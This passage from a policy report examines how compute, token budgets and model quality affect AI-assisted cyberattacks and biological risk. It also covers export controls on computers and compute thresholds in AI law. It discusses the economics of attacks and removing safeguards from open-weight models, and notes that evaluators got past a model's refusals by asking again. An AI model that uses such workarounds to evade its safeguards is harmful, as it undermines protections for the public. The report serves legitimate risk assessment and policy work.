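The tests are also weak evidence of whether attack is getting easier relative to defence. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, AISI increases the attacker's investment, *A*, against a fixed defence, *D*, and success should then rise whatever the balance. Moving from The Last Ones to Zero Energy did increase *D*, and the best models overcame the stronger defence within eight months of first solving the weaker one. A fairer test of the balance would let defenders use the same models to find weak points before the attack and to respond during it.

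### The same model with a larger budget

AISI can use one set of long runs to measure how the token budget affects success rates. It records how many tokens each successful run used before succeeding, and counts that run as a success only at budgets at least that large. Suppose a model attempts a task five times, succeeding after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens and failing once. Its success rate is 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots success rates against token budgets in this way for AISI's short tasks, and finds that all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

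Some tasks need a large token budget before any model can solve them. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. It also estimates that the 80% time horizon of frontier models rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

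The main reason is that tasks which take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI found that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. A larger budget lets a model explore more routes and recover from mistakes, or make separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped least on tasks where the environment keeps changing as the model acts. A network attack is such a task, which suggests that one long attempt may often be a better use of tokens than many short ones.

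Returns still diminish, because success rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 5.4 points per doubling, so reaching 60% at the same pace would take about 2.4 billion tokens. (Böhme and Falk found a similar pattern in random testing of software, where each additional flaw took exponentially more machines.)

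Within the range AISI tested, though, the extra tokens are cheap. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, compared with $5.6 million for the final training run of DeepSeek's V3.

### An exchange rate between progress and budget

A rise from 2 hours to 14 is a 7-fold gain, or about 2.8 doublings. At the February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling,

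2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months

Raising the budget 20-fold therefore increased the horizon about as much as 13 months of newer models would have. A 20-fold increase is 4.3 doublings, so each doubling was equivalent to about three months of newer models.

This exchange rate is rough, partly because the doubling time itself depends on the budget. AISI measured the 4.7-month figure at 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, it found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time shortens in proportion, it falls to about 2.9 months, and the same gain corresponds to much less time.

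| Doubling time | Basis | Months of progress equal to a 7-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 22 |
| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 13 |
| 2.9 months | The February estimate, adjusted for a budget of 50 million tokens | 8 |

The 14-hour figure is also uncertain because it is longer than any task in the suite, and only six tasks take a person 8 hours or more. In May 2026, AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons.

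Another 20-fold increase, to a billion tokens, might not be worth another 13 months. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but each further increase helped less at the largest budgets. The gain also varies with the kind of work. AISI expects more computing to help most where a model can check its own progress, for example by testing whether an attack worked. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

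Extra tokens also can't make up for an ability the model lacks. Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress in The Last Ones before its budget ran out, apparently because it had reached the limit of its skill. In Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6.2 Astra always did, at a median cost of $168. Any exchange rate between newer models and larger budgets would therefore understate the value of switching models for an attacker facing a similar network.

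### Why newer models gain more

Until late 2025, giving models more tokens often did not make them more successful. They lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly over long stretches, so they kept using tokens on attempts that had already gone wrong. Newer models handle long attempts better and can make more progress with the same number of extra tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement between model generations into three parts: how many tasks a model could solve at all, how reliably it solved them, and how few tokens it needed. On the cyber tasks, newer models improved in all three ways, and their gains in tasks solved and reliability were largest on the hardest tasks. Across the other benchmarks, token savings were less consistent than the other two gains. Some tasks become possible only with both a newer model and a large computing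 budget.

AISI's horizons for one recent model and for the frontier in mid-2026 show how the two inputs combine:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Gain from budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6-fold |
| Frontier in mid-2026 | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7-fold |
| Gain from the better model | 3-fold | 3.5-fold | |

The larger budget adds over 3 hours to the weaker model's horizon and 12 hours to the frontier model's, but the proportional gains are close enough that rounding could explain the difference. AISI's trends suggest a stronger effect. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the small budget and the trend is 60% steeper at the large budget, a year of progress multiplies the horizon by about 6 at the small budget and about 17 at the large one, so the proportional benefit of the larger budget would nearly triple. The March study and McFadyen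 and colleagues' curves provide good evidence that newer models gain more, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

If the effect is large, an actor with both the newest model and plenty of chips gains more than the sum of their separate benefits. An actor with a stockpile of chips but only an old model gets less from them. The same complication arose with scale-dependent gains in training, where compute's contribution depended on which algorithms a developer already had.

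### What lies behind a better model

A year of progress in these tests reflects everything developers changed during the year. OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra with more compute, better data, more reinforcement learning or better methods than GPT-5.6 Sol, and developers rarely disclose enough to separate these factors. AISI's comparisons between models therefore cannot show whether compute or algorithms drove the improvement. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, but this cannot show it either, because a company can lower its prices by using better methods, running its chips more efficiently or accepting less profit.

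The two versions of Mythos Preview show that a model's skill can improve sharply without a new product. The increase from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones could be partly luck, because each version made only ten attempts. The change on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because the first version never completed that network. Anthropic had presumably trained or adjusted the model further, but AISI does not report what changed.

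The effect of the token budget is easier to isolate, since AISI compared each model with itself at different budgets. But the result also depends on the software around the model. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI let it work for longer by using compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary. Without some such method, much of the larger budget would be useless. AISI says it cannot precisely separate this software's contribution from the model's.

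### Attackers who rent computing

An attacker who cannot train a frontier model could pay to use a closed one, but its developer can monitor requests, refuse dangerous ones and ban users. The developer of an open-weight model loses this control on release, because an attacker can then run the model on rented chips and remove any safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The strongest it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, released in June. On short tasks GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, but in simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by 5 months on the short tasks and did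 worse on The Last Ones. It sometimes refused a task, and AISI got round the refusals by asking again. (CAISI, looking at GLM-5.2's overall abilities, also found a lag of about six months.)

At the exchange rate above, an attacker could make up for a lag of 4 to 7 months by using 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The lag therefore looks almost irrelevant for attackers with some money, but only where the weaker model can use the extra tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. A larger budget may well compensate for an older model on short tasks, but it seems to compensate much less on long attacks, where an intruder most needs the help.

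Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, soon went further and completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the model's parameters. An open-weight model had thus matched Mythos Preview's first success after little more than three months. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

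How much this gap in reliability protects people depends on whether attackers can tolerate failed attempts. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If each costs $46, the price of a long run with GLM-5.2, the average cost per success is $460. A real network would probably be harder to attack repeatedly, since each failure could alert its defenders. An attacker who does not care which organisation it breaks into can avoid this problem by trying a different one each time. A budget of $1 million would pay for nearly 22,000 attempts. If one network in 100 were weak enough to break into, over 200 would succeed, and doubling the budget would double that number until the attacker ran out of targets.

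Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027, based on a lag of 4 to 6 months. That forecast assumes open-weight developers can keep up with the unusually large jumps of 2026, and AISI cautioned that its July estimate did not predict that they would. Haigh advised patching flaws within hours and disconnecting old systems that nobody can patch or monitor.

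## Biology: models limited by data and laboratory skill

An intruder can attack a computer network using only a computer, but a biological attack also requires laboratory work. The AI models that might help with a biological attack are trained partly on other people's laboratory measurements. Data and practical skill therefore seem to limit attackers more in biology than in cyberattacks, and chips seem to limit them less.

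### Two kinds of model

General language models can explain a technique or suggest why an experiment failed. Biological models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and they predict what a sequence does or generate new ones. A discussion on Lawfare, a law and security site, separates the worry that AI will help novices from the worry that it will extend what experts can do. Language models mainly raise the worry about novices, and biological models the worry about experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that biological models cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

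Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute developed with Nvidia and several universities, was the largest biological model when it appeared in February 2025. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that it has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the standard approximation, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two-thirds as much as DeepSeek's V3, though this estimate is rough because Evo 2 is not an ordinary transformer. Most biological models are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models and finds that the largest biological training runs use about a hundredth as much compute as frontier ones. A former US reporting rule set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, lower than the threshold for other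 models.

Epoch AI thinks the supply and quality of data hold biological AI models back more than compute does. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a US National Academies report. Finding out what a sequence does usually takes an experiment, so a developer with more chips cannot just collect more of this data from the web.

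But the small training runs could also reflect small budgets, since universities develop most of the models in Epoch AI's database. Villalobos and Atanasov report in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that training compute grew more slowly after 2021. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest protein language models kept growing about 3.7-fold a year. That is close to the fourfold yearly growth that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives for the largest AI models of all kinds since 2010. Larger versions of Evo 2 also predicted DNA better than smaller ones, so compute still helps even if data is the tighter limit.

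### Leaving data out

Evo 2's developers tested the importance of data when they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The model had high perplexity on the excluded viruses. Perplexity is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step, so blind guessing among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Evo 2's scores also did not correlate with how well proteins from human viruses function, although the model did well on bacterial and human proteins.

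Arc Institute's March 2026 update, *Evo 2*, reports "effectively random" results when testers tried to get the model to produce proteins from harmful viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for ESM3, a protein model that performed noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developers left out viral proteins. At this scale, a large amount of compute and trillions of letters of other DNA did not make up for the missing viral data.

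The main objection to excluding data from training is that someone can add it later. Epoch AI points out that if a developer publishes a model's parameters, as Arc Institute did, other people can train the model further and may recover the missing ability. Exclusion then protects people only to the extent that the missing data is hard to obtain. It adds a step for an attacker who already has some expertise if the data is public, but if the data is in a secure repository, the attacker has to steal it or produce it in a laboratory.

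Excluding data from training is more useful for a closed model, because the developer also decides who may train it further. Few developers of biological models take such precautions. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but 1.4% of other biological AI models.

### Restricting access to new data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting the data itself, with five levels based on how much the data could help a model learn what makes a virus dangerous. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. At the higher levels, researchers would have to prove their identity, get approval for a particular use and, for the most sensitive data, pass screening in advance.

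For the two highest levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment. They would send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and staff would check the results before releasing them. An independent board would write the rules, which would also bind private laboratories, and scientists could appeal against its decisions. (Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that good control of the data would make it safer to publish models openly.)

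The proposal covers only newly created data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. Data differs from a stock of chips because anyone who obtains a copy has as much of it as the original owner. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but according to *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, they endorsed a broader appeal against harmful uses of AI, which called for a system of data access control. The detailed proposal came later.

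Bloomfield and colleagues based the five levels on the assumption that a model needs sensitive data to gain a sensitive ability. They concede that this assumption needs more testing, and that they would have to revise the system if models could generalise well enough from ordinary data. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) warn that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may also add to a model's abilities. If so, compute and algorithms will matter more, because they affect how much a model can learn from unrestricted data.

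Restrictions could also slow useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this question about early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but this helps only after officials have recognised the outbreak. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a complementary proposal from the nonprofit NTI to check the users of biological AI tools, with stricter checks for riskier tools.

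### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Someone with a capable model still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices do it. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

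Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group.

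Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis in advance. In the table below, a ratio above 1 means that people with language models succeeded more often.

| Measure | Ratio of success rates | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks, combined analysis | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
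| A typical task, combined analysis | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The best estimate is that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to more than a doubling. For the core tasks, a ratio of 1.32 would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 8.7%, or about two more successes per 100 novices.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. A larger share of the language-model group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which is a sign of partial progress.

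Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, though this is weak evidence about cause because people who were struggling may have asked for more help. In AISI's simulated network attacks, by contrast, larger token budgets clearly helped. The heaviest user in the laboratory trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than the smallest budget AISI allowed for a single task. But participants in the trial had to carry out each suggestion by hand and judge whether it had worked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows physical skills better than text does.

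Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so the completion rates do not show how many novices could carry out a real project alone. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case. The participants used models from mid-2025, and newer models or more practised users might do better. The trial did not test experts, who can recognise a wrong answer more easily.

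### How developers judge the risk

Developers have been more cautious than the trial's main result might suggest. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Biological-risk testing has since become routine for general models. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro among the models whose developers assessed these risks before release. In 2026 OpenAI also began offering selected partners access to its life-science models for defensive work through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.

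The developers' caution is compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues looked for a measurable average benefit, while developers asked whether they could rule out a dangerous one. The trial does not rule one out, because its range extends to 2.62. However, a model that beats experts on written questions may still give a novice little practical help, so the companies' tests could overstate the danger. A larger trial with current models would be better evidence than either this trial or the companies' tests.

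### Why better models may not protect people in time

Pilz, Heim and Brown worry most about biology and advise governments to act early against capabilities that heavily favour attackers. Even if a better model quickly designs a treatment or vaccine, people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

Suppose, for illustration, that design takes one month, testing six, and manufacture and distribution five. An AI model that made design ten times as fast would cut the total from 12 months to 11.1. The 27 days saved would still matter, because cases that double every two weeks would nearly quadruple in that time. But most of the delay would remain, and more computing power would not remove it unless it also sped up testing, manufacture and distribution.

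Protecting everyone is also expensive, because a million people need a million doses. In that respect, doses are more like the interceptors in Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile model than like a software patch. But an infectious disease can spread without further effort from the attacker.

Trump and colleagues doubt that defenders would get enough warning. A White House order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process, focused on cybersecurity, in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues consider this process useful for software but poorly suited to biology, where assessing a model's risks may take weeks or months. Biological expertise is also scattered among hospitals, universities, public-health laboratories and companies, so giving early access to a few large partners would leave out many of the people who need it.

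These arguments do not show that attackers have the overall advantage. Attackers face physical obstacles too, and more than 90% of the novices in the trial failed to complete the core tasks even with an equipped laboratory. The case for an attacker's advantage is strongest when a group can already do the laboratory work and the defenders have prepared little.

### The case for broad defences

Some defences work against many diseases, so defenders can build them before they know what an attacker will use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends using AI to monitor for outbreaks, to test new defensive technology quickly and to screen people who ask for access to biological tools. It argues that these measures could shift the offence-defence balance while preserving beneficial uses.

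Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request. Trump and colleagues consider this a good place to start because it controls a physical step, which an attacker cannot avoid by downloading a better model. They cite research in which AI design tools made screening harder, but defenders could strengthen it when they had early warning and a way to test improvements. Trump and colleagues also point to proposals for a common global standard, because screening is much less useful if some suppliers skip it.

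The case for broad defences is persuasive because much of the slow work can be done before an attack. They also help against natural outbreaks, which makes their cost easier to justify. However, monitoring can produce false alarms, and health services need enough staff and equipment to act on real ones. Broad defences are unlikely to replace specific treatments, but they can allow more time to develop them. For example, detecting an outbreak a month earlier would let researchers and manufacturers start that much sooner.

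## US export limits on fast computers, 1991-2006

DNA screening restricts a physical product that an attacker would need. The United States tried something similar with fast computers by requiring exporters to get a licence before selling machines above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia. The government raised that limit almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002 because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

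### What the controls measured

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the US government, dates the policy to the 1940s. The policy was meant to stop rivals from using Western computers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, break codes or detect submarines. Until the mid-1980s, American firms needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. By then, factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and the Commerce Department began lifting controls on them in 1985.

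From 1984 the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of the fastest computers, using a list of about ten models. In June 1991 they replaced the list with a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter could calculate a machine's CTP from its hardware alone. The formula started with how many operations each processor could theoretically perform per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handled, and to a lesser extent reflected how fast data moved inside the machine. One MTOPS was roughly a million floating-point operations per second.

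CTP measured a computer's speed, whereas training compute measures the total number of operations used to train a model. A computer rated at 1,500 MTOPS performs about 1.5 billion operations in one second and 15 billion in ten, but its rating is the same however long it runs.

In January 1996 the government sorted destinations into four tiers, as described in GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits the executive branch for Congress.)

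- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences.
- Tier 2, which covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military ones above 2,000.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially nothing.

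### From 195 to 190,000

The table shows the main increases. The first two rows give the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer and needed special safeguards, and the other rows give the licensing limit for tier 3.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Main reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | US-Japanese agreement replaced the list of models |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Clinton administration wanted to promote exports |
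| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Faster workstations and the end of the Cold War |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Rapid technological change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor machines expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Rapid technological change |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32-processor machines expected in early 2002 |

The January 2001 change also merged tier 2 into tier 1, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

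The last increase in the limit relied on a forecast that proved wrong, and it came before the market had made the old limit unenforceable. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would sell 32-processor servers using Intel's Itanium chip by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no market for it. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit, and the Commerce Department had not checked it with a formal study of foreign supply.

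### Ordinary processors became faster

Supercomputers once used specialised processors that few companies made. In the early 1990s, manufacturers began building supercomputers from the microprocessors used in office workstations. These chips improved much faster than the specialised ones because a mass market paid for their development. By 1995, a workstation with one processor could match a single-processor supercomputer of the late 1980s. By August 2000, the fastest mass-market chip was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), at least twice the rating at which a whole computer counted as a supercomputer in 1994.

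A powerful computer can still be hard for a government to control if it is hard to track. Goodman and colleagues list features that make tracking difficult, including small size, a low starting price, sales through dealers and a large number of units in use. Manufacturers told them they would lose track of their machines once there were somewhere between about 200 and several thousand.

Expandable machines made the limits harder to enforce. For a few hundred thousand dollars, a customer could buy a small version of Silicon Graphics' Challenge computer that fell below the performance limit at the time, then add processors later without the manufacturer's help. Thousands of these machines were already in use. Goodman and colleagues judged that exports of such models could no longer be controlled about two years after they went on sale, when a second-hand market had formed.

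Officials could respond by raising the limit, but each increase also gave up control over whatever military work the newly permitted machines could do.

### Many permitted machines could work together

The limits applied to each computer and did not restrict how many a buyer could own, so buyers could also exceed any limit the government chose by clustering, or linking ordinary computers to work on one problem. GAO reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. One cluster pictured in its report was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

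Clustering is a form of accumulation, but it also depended on a technical advance, software that divides work among machines. This software had become widely available, some of it free, and linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

A cluster is still slower than the combined speed of its computers would suggest, and how much slower depends on the problem. Suppose a calculation takes 100 hours on one computer and 99% of it can be divided among machines. With 20 machines it takes 1 + 99/20, or about 6 hours. If only 80% can be divided, 20 machines take 24 hours, and adding more can't reduce the time below 20 hours.

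This arithmetic leaves out the time machines spend exchanging data. In 1995, the networks between clustered workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside a purpose-built parallel machine. Clusters did well on image analysis, where each part of the problem is nearly independent of the others, and badly on weather prediction, where the parts constantly affect each other.

The Commerce Department's technical advisers studied three replacements for MTOPS, including counting processors, but GAO found that none would solve the clustering problem. Controlling the equipment that links computers also looked unpromising, because factories worldwide made it.

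In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put into effect a December 2005 agreement under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. According to GAO (2006), the president's report said the new formula was easier to calculate and better at separating special-order machines from commercial ones. The formula gave extra weight to vector computers, whose processors work on whole lists of numbers at once. This was sensible because a buyer would find these specialised machines harder to replace with a cluster. But the formula still measured hardware, and Wassenaar members agreed to raise its limit too in 2009.

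### The Stanford test

Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to decide whether any limit was defensible. They argued that the policy rested on three premises:

1. Some important military problems need very fast computers.
2. Countries of concern have the skills to work on those problems.
3. The computers have features that make them controllable.

To test the first and third premises, they compared two speeds. The lower bound was the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern could get anyway, either because exporters could not control it or because the country could build it. The upper bound was the speed required by the least demanding important application that needed a faster computer than that. A limit below the lower bound cannot be enforced, and a limit above the upper bound allows exports of computers that can run that application. If no important application needs more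 speed than the lower bound, the policy has no purpose.

The estimated lower bound for mid-1995 was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military applications, including sonar and radar work, began at about 7,000, and another, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore pass the test, and the government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers fails the test because a military organisation could get a faster machine through a dealer or a civilian buyer.

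Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, so they recommended annual reviews. The government kept the 7,000 limit until July 1999. If the forecast was right, the limit was unenforceable for about two years.

The test also showed that the controls no longer protected much. Many of the roughly 600 research and development applications they examined needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. They concluded that it was no longer possible to control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon. Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in 1998. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* found the controls still viable but much weaker. The three struggled to find applications that were extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and severely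 held back without a computer whose export could be controlled.

The test depends on good data about what rivals could do, and the government had collected little. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that, except for nuclear weapons, officials had not worked out how particular countries might use fast computers or what speeds they would need. The president's report of August 2000 covered only 22 of 172 known military applications that ran on machines below the new limit.

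### Did the controls buy time and visibility?

A control can be worthwhile even if rivals eventually get round it. Goodman and colleagues argued that effective controls made a rival country risk detection, pay more, wait longer and do without the manufacturer's support. The government could also use licences to learn who was buying fast machines and for what.

The Cold War record supports the argument about delay. Goodman and colleagues knew of few cases in which a country of concern had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. Domestic substitutes were slow. China's Galaxy-II, which passed its tests in 1992, ran at 400 million floating-point operations per second, while a large American Cray C90 of the period was rated at about 21,000 MTOPS, some 50 times as much.

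Controls also encouraged rivals to build their own machines. India had bought a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but the conditions of sale kept scientists in other fields from using it. Partly in response, Indian institutes built parallel computers from Western chips that anyone could buy. One of these, the Param 8600 of 1992, reached 1.5 billion operations per second. Indian developers later sold or installed Param machines in Russia, Germany and elsewhere.

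By 2002 US agencies disagreed about whether export limits could still cause delay. The State Department said clustering meant that nobody could control high performance computing effectively. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not comparable in capability to a purpose-built machine. GAO sided with Defense on this point, and criticised the new limit for letting countries buy machines they had struggled to build. That position is in tension with GAO's own conclusion in 2000 that clusters had made the controls ineffective.

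Both positions can be partly right, because some problems divide well among machines and others don't. Clusters were also easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. GAO noted that this would be less of an obstacle in China and India, where skilled labour was cheap. The controls probably still delayed some demanding work in 2002, but nobody had measured by how much.

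Controls could delay exports of ordinary commercial computers only briefly, by about two years if a model became uncontrollable two years after its release. By 2002, even the remaining controls covered little military work, since computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own needs.

The evidence that licensing let the United States track exported computers is weaker. Licences could specify where a computer had to stay and how its owner could use it, and American officials were supposed to check. The Chinese government decided when checks in China took place, and more than 700 were outstanding in January 2002. Licensing did produce a record of who had applied. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one, so by then the controls served more to record buyers than to block sales. That record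 was useful only if the buyers kept the machines and used them as promised, which the United States often could not confirm.

### Limits on machines and limits on training runs

Current US controls on chip sales to China resemble the MTOPS rules most closely. They again rely on a measure of hardware performance, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains that one criterion is a "Total Processing Performance" of 4,800. They also have the same weakness as the old rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls cannot by themselves prevent a buyer from combining weaker chips.

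Most thresholds in AI law instead apply to the total computation in a training run. Developers cannot get around such a limit by clustering chips, because 10²⁴ FLOP is the same amount of computation on 100 chips or 10,000. Faster chips do not let a developer achieve more with that amount, but they make it cheaper, so more developers reach a fixed threshold each year, much as workstations began to count as "supercomputers" in the early 1990s.

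Better methods weaken a training threshold more directly. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a law sets its threshold at that level. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, close to the lower estimates for language models, the same capability takes about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP two years later, and its developer no longer has to comply. To keep covering it, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year. The MTOPS limit had to be raised instead, and it rose about 1.9-fold a year on average between 1991 and 2002.

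Better algorithms and software also weakened the MTOPS limits. Goodman and colleagues observed that these improvements tended to reduce the computing power needed for a given military problem. They had also heard that scientists with poor hardware compensated with better algorithms, and thought this might be true in some cases. But they judged that methods changed more slowly than hardware in the fields they studied, so faster chips caused most of the weakening.

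The Stanford test applies to AI with one change. In 1995, a rival could freely obtain a computer but still had to write or acquire the software for its military problem. An attacker today can also download a trained model. The lower bound therefore depends on the best open-weight model as well as on the chips an attacker can buy, and it can rise suddenly when a developer releases a better one.

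## Compute thresholds in AI law

Export licences could block a sale, but no compute threshold in force in late 2026 prohibits training a model. A developer whose model crosses a threshold has to test the model, report on it or publish a safety plan. The threshold's effect therefore depends on which models it covers and on how regulators and defenders use the resulting information.

### What each threshold triggers

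US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to tell the government about current and planned work on such models, how they protected the parameters, and what testers found when they tried to make the models misbehave (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Evo 2, released the next month, was trained with about 22 times as many operations as the biological threshold.

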